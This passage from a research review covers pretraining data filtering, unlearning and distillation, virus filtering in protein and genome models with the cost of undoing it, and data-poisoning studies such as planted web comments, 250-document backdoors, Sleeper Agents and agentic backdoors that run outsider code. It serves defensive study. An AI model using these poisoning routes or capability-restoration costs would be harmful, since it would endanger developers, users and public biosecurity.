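| Protection | General text | Biology questions | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
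| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone, and DETER did only slightly more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. The advantage was only threefold at 113 million parameters, so it grew quickly with model size. Adding RMU after training helped far less at every size.

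Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of 15 or 20 novels, and 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. An attacker could train on that much text very quickly. Shilov's counts are much higher for filtering too, because the studies attack different models in different ways. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering on medical questions, but token filtering caught up with DETER. They suggest combining the two, which nobody has tested yet.

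A mistaken label can do more harm in suppression than in filtering, because the model trains against any harmless document that ends up in the suppression set. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used a stricter cutoff for suppression. Their filter caught 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it flagged were medical. The suppression set was 94% medical but contained only about half of the medical documents. At 521 million parameters, starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining made the model somewhat harder to retrain than starting at the beginning, but it did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model per setting, and only on medicine, so it is not yet clear whether the growing advantage would hold for a large model and a dangerous subject.

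### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

All of these methods require a developer to choose the subject before pretraining starts. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to choose it after pretraining and still get lasting removal.

The researchers first tested the best result that ordinary unlearning could achieve. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions on both languages matched those of the English-only model almost exactly. The fine-tuned model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model. A new model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same predictions, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A similar experiment with arithmetic gave the same result. Two models can therefore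 behave almost identically while one of them still holds the knowledge in its weights. This strongly supports the view that fine-tuning only hides knowledge.

Distillation means training one model to copy another's predictions, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose making a model unlearn the unwanted subject, then distilling it into a fresh model. They tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU and MaxEnt. The fresh models resisted retraining much better than the unlearned ones, and in some cases almost as well as models trained on filtered data. They were less resistant when the unlearning had worked badly, as it did with RMU on arithmetic.

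Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and letting distillation repair it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the unlearned weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the model unchanged, and setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 restarts it from random weights. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation as that retraining, in addition to the computation already used to train the original model. In the language test, resistance rose roughly in proportion to computation, so no setting gave most of the benefit for little computation.

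The results were weaker on real hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and tested it on the WMDP questions. UNDO made both RMU and MaxEnt harder to undo, but the MMLU score fell by almost 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general performance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that a full-length run would do better.

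### The case for deciding late

A developer who plans to distill can keep adjusting the unlearning until the model behaves well, and only then start the long training run. The developer also gets to see what the model can do before deciding what to remove, which is the main advantage of acting late. This would help most when a dangerous ability comes from combining documents that look harmless individually. The extra cost is small if the company was going to distill the model anyway. GRAM allows some of this flexibility, since a developer using it has to choose the subjects early but can decide later who gets access to them.

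Lee and colleagues labeled under 0.01% of the pretraining data. A filter has to judge all of it, but people who build filters also label only a small sample and leave the rest to a classifier that needs little compute, so the saving in labels is smaller than it first appears. An unlearned model that writes gibberish whenever the text is about virology is, in effect, a classifier too. It will miss some passages, and the new model can learn from those. Good test results don't show that the unlearned model suppresses the subject everywhere in the pretraining text. Deciding late also means that a model with the dangerous knowledge exists in the meantime, and somebody could steal or misuse it.

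Unlearning before distillation may be worthwhile even for a developer with a good filter. Suppose a company keeps the location of one data center secret, and a harmless web page names the city of another. A model trained on the secret will give some probability to the secret city when it predicts the city name on that page. A new model trained to match those probabilities can learn the secret, even though no document in its training data contains it.

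## Filtering in protein and genome models

Protein and genome models learn from biological sequences much as chatbots learn from text, by predicting hidden or upcoming letters. The letters stand for the amino acids in a protein or the bases in DNA. Developers usually publish the weights and can't control how people use them, so leaving viral sequences out of the training data became the usual way to keep a model from helping somebody design a dangerous virus.

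Black, Hanke and colleagues describe two prominent cases in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from an official US list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release weights openly. The strength of that reason depends on how well the filtering holds up when people later modify the model.

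### Protein models trained with and without viruses

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and other institutions published a detailed test of filtering, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained new models using the design of ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* that 253 of the 1,196 recent biology models in its database were fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and that ESM-2 was by far the most common starting point.

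The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters. The team trained each on about 315 billion tokens, one per amino acid, from a public collection of nearly 50 million proteins. For each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on filtered versions.

Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the collection). The next removed proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote (0.26%), and the one after that removed proteins from all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removed proteins that resemble viral ones, which brought the total to 4.77%, so most of what it removed was not viral. The team trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on the unfiltered data and on the data left by each of the two widest filters.

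Maiwald and colleagues compared the models on three tasks. In the first, they hid one amino acid at a time and measured the average prediction error for a protein $x$:

$$\mathrm{error}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{1}{q_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions tested, and $q_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct amino acid at position $i$ when only that position is hidden. The unit is the nat. An increase of 0.17 nats means this probability is typically about 16% lower.

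The second task was to rank mutations by their effect on a protein. The team compared each ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. In the third task, they used the model's internal activity to predict which amino acids touch in the folded protein despite being far apart along the chain.

The table shows how removing all viruses changed the results on viral proteins, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

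| Parameters | Prediction error (nats) | Mutation ranking (correlation) | Contacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 | no material loss |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 | no material loss |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

The losses grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with one. For non-viral mutations, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering never changed prediction error on non-viral proteins by more than 0.008 nats, and contact prediction on them improved slightly in the two largest models.

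Widening the filter helped, but not in proportion to the data removed. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. The benefit of the widest filter was larger at 3 billion parameters.

These results come from one training run per model. Maiwald and colleagues stopped training after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing at that point, so a full-length run would probably have shown a larger effect.

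### Most of the loss was in one family of viruses

The increase in prediction error differed greatly between viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses, a family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase among families with at least 20 test proteins. They made up 18% of the viral test proteins but only 3% of the viral proteins in the training data, so the average increase would have been smaller on a test set with the same mix as the training data.

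For safety, the losses on particular dangerous viruses matter more than any average. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses from the training data raised the error on influenza A by only 0.008 nats. The error rose by 0.070 nats on other human pathogens on official control lists and by 0.361 on the remaining human viruses, many of them retroviruses. In the largest model, the correlation for mutation ranking also fell unevenly, by 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Retroviruses were the only family with a statistically clear decline.

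Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins better than proteins from any other family, and in the larger models, filtering tended to worsen predictions more for families that the unfiltered model predicted well. The small loss on influenza may therefore mean that these models learned little about influenza from its sequences even without filtering. ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, so filtering might remove more from a stronger model.

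### The price of restoring what the filter removed

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins and measured how much computation each needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. For the largest model, matching the unfiltered model's prediction error took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. That takes 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The range is wide because they scored this model at only four points during fine-tuning. Even 24 exaFLOPs is less than half a percent of the computation used to pretrain the model.

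An attacker might need less than that, because mutation ranking in the same model recovered after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or roughly $16 to $23 of compute. The compute needed also varied between viruses. At 650 million parameters, recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs for proteins from bacterial and unclassified viruses, and 1.2 to 1.7 for those from the listed human pathogens. Performance on influenza A, which had fallen little, recovered before the first measurement.

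Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the error rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which is more than it had risen from filtering but far too small to deter someone interested only in viruses. Performance on some individual laboratory datasets did not fully recover, even where the average did.

Training on non-viral data restored some of the lost ability. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, but only 33% on a separate set of viral measurements. An unfiltered model given the same training stayed ahead. In the language models that O'Brien and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore any lost ability. The difference makes sense if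 predicting mutations is partly a general skill, since viral proteins are subject to many of the same physical constraints as the proteins of bacteria or people.

### Two attacks on Evo 2

Two groups fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 in 2025. Neither had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so their results show whether fine-tuning helped but not what share of the lost ability it restored.

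Black and colleagues fine-tuned the model on genomes from 110 viruses that infect humans. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the prediction error, so lower is better. Median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on those viruses, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 viruses left out of the fine-tuning. A control model fine-tuned on bacterial viruses reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

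Black and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned model could identify mutations that help the Covid virus escape antibodies, although it had not been trained on that virus. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the original model and the control did no better than chance. EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 0.8, so it is the better choice for these predictions. Black and colleagues point out that a single fine-tuned genome model might be useful for many other tasks, which they did not test. They had also shortened the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have weakened it.

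Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured how far recovery spreads from one virus to another. After less than one chip-hour of fine-tuning on related species, the model predicted a held-out species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Recovery spread poorly to a different genus, the next level up in biological classification. In one viral family, perplexity fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA, and in another it hardly changed.

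Mutation ranking improved more clearly. The average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 chip-hours, which would cost about $116 at Maiwald's price. The new score was close to that of an ESM-2 model trained with viral proteins, but ESM-2 is weak on viruses, so a similar score doesn't indicate strong performance.

Wei and colleagues also got almost the same correlation, 0.159, without fine-tuning Evo 2, by training a simple statistical model on its internal activations. They conclude that Evo 2 already contained useful knowledge despite the filter. However, some of this score came from the method itself. The same method applied to Llama, a language model with no training on DNA sequences, produced a correlation about two thirds as high. Wei and colleagues describe the overall correlations as modest and say that people could not readily exploit them to cause harm.

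### Why studies disagree about durability

O'Brien and colleagues called their filtered language models tamper-resistant, whereas Maiwald and colleagues say that filtering is not durable. Yet the attacks in the two studies used similar amounts of computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues, on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, used about

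$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, or 13 exaFLOPs. This is just below the range for restoring the largest protein model. O'Brien and colleagues were comparing filtering with repairs that attackers can undo within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and by that standard their filter did very well. Maiwald and colleagues were asking whether it would stop somebody with a small budget.

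Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. One run of the attack takes about ten hours on one chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour. But after the attack, the filtered models still had less knowledge than the unfiltered one, so the estimate covers only a partial recovery. A better attack, such as the 126-step one by Rosati and colleagues, might be cheaper.

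Exam scores and prediction error can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. A model may match an unfiltered one's error on medical text by learning the vocabulary and style without learning many facts. This may be why the document-filtered model in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments caught up after 0.1 million tokens, while O'Brien's models had not fully regained their exam scores after 305 million. A similar gap appeared in Wei's experiments, where fine-tuning Evo 2 on influenza sequences greatly reduced its perplexity on them but barely improved its predictions of how deadly a strain was to mice. In the protein models, by contrast, the more practical skill of ranking mutations returned first. Neither measure can reliably substitute for the other, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects any of these scores for protein models to the ability to cause harm.

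Filtering had no significant effect on how well protein models with fewer than 650 million parameters ranked viral mutations, possibly because small models have little of this ability to begin with. A study limited to such models would have found the filter useless for this task and would have had no lost ability to try to restore.

Researchers also disagree about whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that as models grow, the text needed to undo filtering becomes a smaller share of the pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues report the opposite for protein models and suggest that the computation required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. Their evidence is strongest up to 650 million parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model took three to six times as much computation to restore as the 650-million-parameter one, but it also uses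 about four times as much per token, so the number of tokens needed may not have risen.

The estimate of less than $100 excludes the dataset, which may be the most expensive part of the attack. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate assumes a suitable dataset is readily available, which may not always be true. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with a ready-made collection of expert papers. Someone without one would have to find the right papers and judge which were useful, and a person who could do that well might not need the model's help. Assembling a dataset is much easier for viral proteins, because public databases already hold most of the relevant sequences, labeled by virus.

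Fine-tuning also takes some technical skill, but that barrier is getting lower. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists removing safeguards from open biology models as one way AI coding tools could increase risk. GovAI concludes that when the data is public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

Filtering should last longer when the missing data is not public. In the 650-million-parameter protein models, removing some viral families did little harm to predictions for the others, which suggests that a model needs data from a family to become good at it. Wei's finding that recovery spreads poorly between genera is consistent with this. Maiwald and colleagues see this as encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on dangerous pathogens. Such restrictions would work best for data that laboratories have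 not yet published, since nobody can take back viral sequences that people have already downloaded.

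## Experiments that plant poisoned data and try to undo it

Filters can detect hazardous biology papers by their shared vocabulary and viral proteins by their labels in public databases. Poisoned data offers far fewer such signals, because the attacker chooses it to look ordinary. Some developers publish their filtering tools, so an attacker can run a text through them and revise it until it passes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that the developer also has an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

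Researchers study poisoning by planting it in their own models. Because they know the trigger, they can check whether the planted behavior survives a repair, which a developer dealing with a real attack usually couldn't do.

### Ways into the training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten popular datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and described two ways an outsider could guarantee that chosen material enters such datasets. Some publishers release a list of web addresses instead of the data, so the content at an address can change before a developer downloads it. Other datasets contain periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, and a malicious edit only has to last until the snapshot is taken. By their conservative estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

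The researchers proposed integrity checks for the lists. The publisher records a digital fingerprint of each item, and the download tool rejects any item that no longer matches. They also supplied a patch that adds support for these checks to the most popular tool. An integrity check shows only that an item hasn't changed since the publisher recorded it, so it can't catch text that was malicious from the start. They proposed protecting the snapshots by collecting pages in a random order, or by holding back new edits until trusted moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones.

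Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages that no moderator reviews. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on somebody else's page would end up in a training set. They looked for comment sections on about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, replaced the comments in their own saved copies, and ran the results through the Olmo 3 team's filters. They posted nothing on live sites. The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

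$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

About one attempt in 750 would therefore succeed. The true rate may be lower, because some sites have protections against automated posting that a saved copy doesn't show.

The filters rejected about 95% of the pages with planted comments, but they also rejected about 93% of such pages with their original comments. They were mostly catching low-quality pages and barely distinguished planted comments from genuine ones. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but left about two thirds of the slanted claims.

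All the evidence that such poisoning works comes from researchers who poisoned their own models, not from confirmed attacks on deployed ones. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. One may have happened since, and a backdoor could easily have gone unnoticed.

### How many documents it takes

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data of each. The documents were meant to teach the model a simple behavior, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. 250 documents were enough to create this backdoor at every model size, but 100 were not. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

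Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of the poison in a larger training set. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two further tests. In one, the team resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a chatbot to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

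In a corpus of 9.7 billion documents, like Olmo 3's, 250 poisoned documents would be about one in 39 million. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000 would flag 9.7 million harmless documents along with the poisoned ones. Nobody could check that many by hand, but a developer could discard them all and lose only 0.1% of the corpus.

Imperfect filtering still raises the attacker's costs. If $n$ poisoned documents have to get through and the filter has recall $R$, the attacker must plant about

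$$N = \frac{n}{1-R}$$

If a filter has a recall of 98%, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the training set must get 12,500 as far as the filter. At Graf's success rate of one in 750, that would take about 9 million attempts at posting a comment, compared with about 190,000 without the filter. However, a filter's recall on known poison is a poor guide to its recall on text that an attacker has revised to evade it.

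Gibberish is also an unusually easy behavior to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

### What clean post-training leaves in place

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early study, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that later safety training on clean data did not remove them. But they added the backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, so the experiment didn't show what an outsider could achieve by publishing poisoned web pages.

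Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this more directly. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers and trained them to prefer better answers over worse ones. They tried four planted behaviors:

- Producing gibberish after a trigger survived, in some models for every prompt, and it survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Without the trigger, the models' output looked normal.
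- Repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger survived too, and the larger models leaked more.
- Favoring one product over another, or one false fact over a true one, survived without needing any trigger.
- Complying with harmful requests after a trigger did not measurably survive.

The failure of the last behavior, answering requests the model should refuse, conflicts with *Sleeper Agents*. Safety training directly opposes this behavior by teaching the model to refuse such requests. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their models, which received only about 5% of a full training run, were too weak to learn the pattern. The trigger still often made the answers incoherent, so the clean training had not fully erased the poison's effects.

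In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reproduced the gibberish and prompt-leaking backdoors in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the usual amount for its size, which suggests that Zhang's results were not just due to short training.

Poisoning is more dangerous in agents, because they can act on a computer as well as write text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data so that a trigger would make the agent run a program supplied by an outsider. The later training, which was all clean, consisted of fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

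They compared two kinds of trigger: ordinary text that could turn up naturally in a particular target's work, and an odd string that an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after all three clean stages.

| Parameters | Naturally occurring trigger | Inserted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
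| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest agent and the naturally occurring trigger, the second stage of clean training lowered the rate only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. If every try had the same chance $p$ of success, then

$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927$$

gives $p \approx 0.08$. An 8% chance per try would therefore be enough to produce the headline figure. Hu and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

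Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor, since the poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on normal tasks and issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger. Even with the trigger, testers would have seen little right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The backdoor emerged during the first stage of clean training.

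The attack weakened sharply with less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the inserted trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 tries per prompt. Souly's gibberish backdoor had a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents. More complicated behavior may need more poison, although the clean post-training probably accounts for some of the difference.

Graf and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of poisoning persisted less in larger models. They planted a preference for one company over its rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, again by poisoning 0.1% of the tokens. Before post-training, the poison raised the share of comparisons favoring the chosen company by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, the effect was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

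The disagreement may come from differences in the planted behaviors. A general preference can affect many ordinary answers, so clean training may correct it. Clean examples that never contain a trigger don't directly train the model to respond differently to that trigger. But Zhang's planted preferences survived in models with up to 7 billion parameters, so this can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has tested persistence in a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check which ones survive.

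Continuing to pretrain on clean text may help. Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 more steps, and their language-switching backdoor, which had worked almost every time, slowly weakened. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier batches, in a way they could not explain.

### Unlearning with a complete list of the poison

Repair should be easiest when the developer has identified every poisoned example. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods all the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. For a model like Olmo 3, 10% would be nearly five days on as many as 1,024 chips. The researchers tested the methods on a small image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned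 to judge whether film reviews were positive.

No method matched retraining across different kinds of poison. Continuing to train on the clean data worked fairly well against poison meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. In one image test, it raised the poisoned model's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining without the poison. Clean training usually failed against poison aimed at specific inputs, even though overall accuracy looked fine. Gradient ascent on the poisoned examples reduced the effect of targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. *MUBox* (2025), another comparison of unlearning methods on image classifiers, also found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

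The team also designed a harmless kind of poison for detecting traces that other tests miss. They added random noise $\xi$ to some training examples, too faint to see in an image, and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated for each example

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which a small change to the clean example would raise the model's error fastest, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\langle g, \xi\rangle$ measures how well $g$ lines up with the noise $\xi$. If the model had never been trained on the noise, $I$ would average zero over many examples. An average clearly above zero shows that the noise has affected the weights.

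The usual check uses a model's error on an example to try to tell whether the model was trained on it. Most of the eight methods appeared to have worked by that check, but the noise test still found traces after all eight.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked only on linear and logistic regression models. Poisoned examples move the weights much further than randomly chosen clean ones do, so reversing the change may take more steps than the budget allows. They also move the weights almost at right angles to the direction clean examples move them, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the change. Both explanations are plausible for language models too.

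Repair has worked better in some cases where the poison entered during fine-tuning. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, poisoned models that summarize documents so that, even without a trigger, they would reverse the tone of a text, for example, or distort its facts. They estimated how much each training example influenced the model, since poison has to have a strong influence to work, and then checked the most influential examples for suspicious content. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. Gradient ascent on the flagged examples restored about 85% of the original behavior on average, with a quarter to a sixth of the computation needed for full retraining. Against attackers who tried to evade the method, it still restored about 80%.

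This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. The training stage can't be the only reason, though, because the poison Pawelczyk added to GPT-2 during fine-tuning stayed there. The poison in the summarization models had no hidden trigger and made up at least 2.5% of a small dataset, so its effects were easier to find. Estimating each document's influence would be far harder for a pretraining corpus with 250 poisoned documents among billions.

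### When some of the poison is missing

Retraining without the poisoned data removes its effects only if the developer has found nearly all of it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes experiments in which manipulated examples made up 1% of the training data. Even when the researchers could identify 80% of those examples, retraining without them did not remove the harm, because the new model learned it again from the remaining examples. Souly's count suggests the same could happen in a language model. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents and the developer found 1,000, the remaining 250 would be enough to install the gibberish backdoor again.

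In this situation, changing the existing model can work better than retraining. A method called selective synaptic dampening finds the weights that matter much more for the known poison than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. In the same experiments, it removed one kind of backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the manipulated examples, probably because all the poisoned examples relied on the same weights, so a few were enough to locate them. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) refined the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

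This result is an exception to the rule that retraining is the best possible repair, but a narrow one. The backdoor was simple: a fixed pattern in an image triggers a wrong label. Pawelczyk tested the same method along with seven others, and it did not fully remove the poison in those tests, even with a complete list of the poisoned data.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A developer who has found no poisoned examples can only search the model itself. In 2020, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began the TrojAI program to work on this problem. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways of detecting a backdoor.

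Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behavior to an input that causes it. It takes much more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the program's contests, especially as the models grew.

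Language makes this search much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token phrases, and a trigger could also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable assume a dishonest trainer, but in practice defenders also can't reliably find backdoors planted by much weaker attackers.

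Detectors also find flaws that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A tester who finds such a flaw may not be able to tell whether someone sabotaged the model or just trained it badly, but it is worth fixing in either case.

A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues call removing one completely without harming normal performance an unsolved scientific problem. The program's methods could reduce the threat, but defenders could not be sure that a treated model was clean.

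### Stopping poison before training

Since repair is unreliable, a developer has good reason to keep poisoned data out of training, but the filters used for other harms are poorly suited to finding it. A filter that looks for improbable text might catch gibberish but would probably pass a fluent paragraph praising one brand of printer. Hu's poisoned documents could also read as ordinary technical writing, and Hu and colleagues think a filter would have to catch nearly all of them because the attack needed so few.

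Where a text came from may be a better guide to whether it is poisoned than its content. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the main text of a page, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Developers could also compare copies of a page over time and treat newly added comments as riskier. Websites could require accounts or limit automated posts. Around 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so changing its default settings could protect many of them.

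A developer who discards public discussions also loses useful explanations that appear nowhere else. This loss would probably matter most in languages with little text online, where an attacker needs fewer pages to make up a large share of the training data in those languages. Provenance checks work only if trusted sources stay trustworthy, and an attacker can edit Wikipedia shortly before a snapshot is taken.

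*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned fine-tuning data still affects a model after filtering and paraphrasing, even when the defender knows how the attacker made it.

Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. These precautions don't require knowing the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command. They do much less against a planted preference for one company's products, because no single answer would look dangerous.

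## Experiments on toxicity, refusal and character

Models can learn bad behavior from ordinary web text as well as from the deliberately planted data used in the poisoning experiments. They may insult people, help a user plan a fraud, or deceive the person they are working for. Experiments since 2023 suggest that filtering out the worst text helps much less with this behavior than with hazardous knowledge, and that it can even make a model easier to misuse.

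### Early doubts about toxicity filters

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues tried several ways of using an automatic toxicity score during pretraining. One was to discard the passages that scored badly. Keeping every passage and putting a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it worked better. The model learned what both kinds of text look like, and the researchers then put the "good" marker in the prompt when generating text. Models trained this way wrote less toxic text than models that learned to avoid toxicity only in later fine-tuning. The models tested were small, with only about 100 million parameters.

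In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, published the same year, Longpre and colleagues measured how a toxicity filter affects models. Models trained on filtered data produced less toxic text but were worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

However, few people use a model straight after pretraining, so its behavior after post-training matters more. Filtering the pretraining data could make post-training easier or harder.

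### Adding toxic text on purpose

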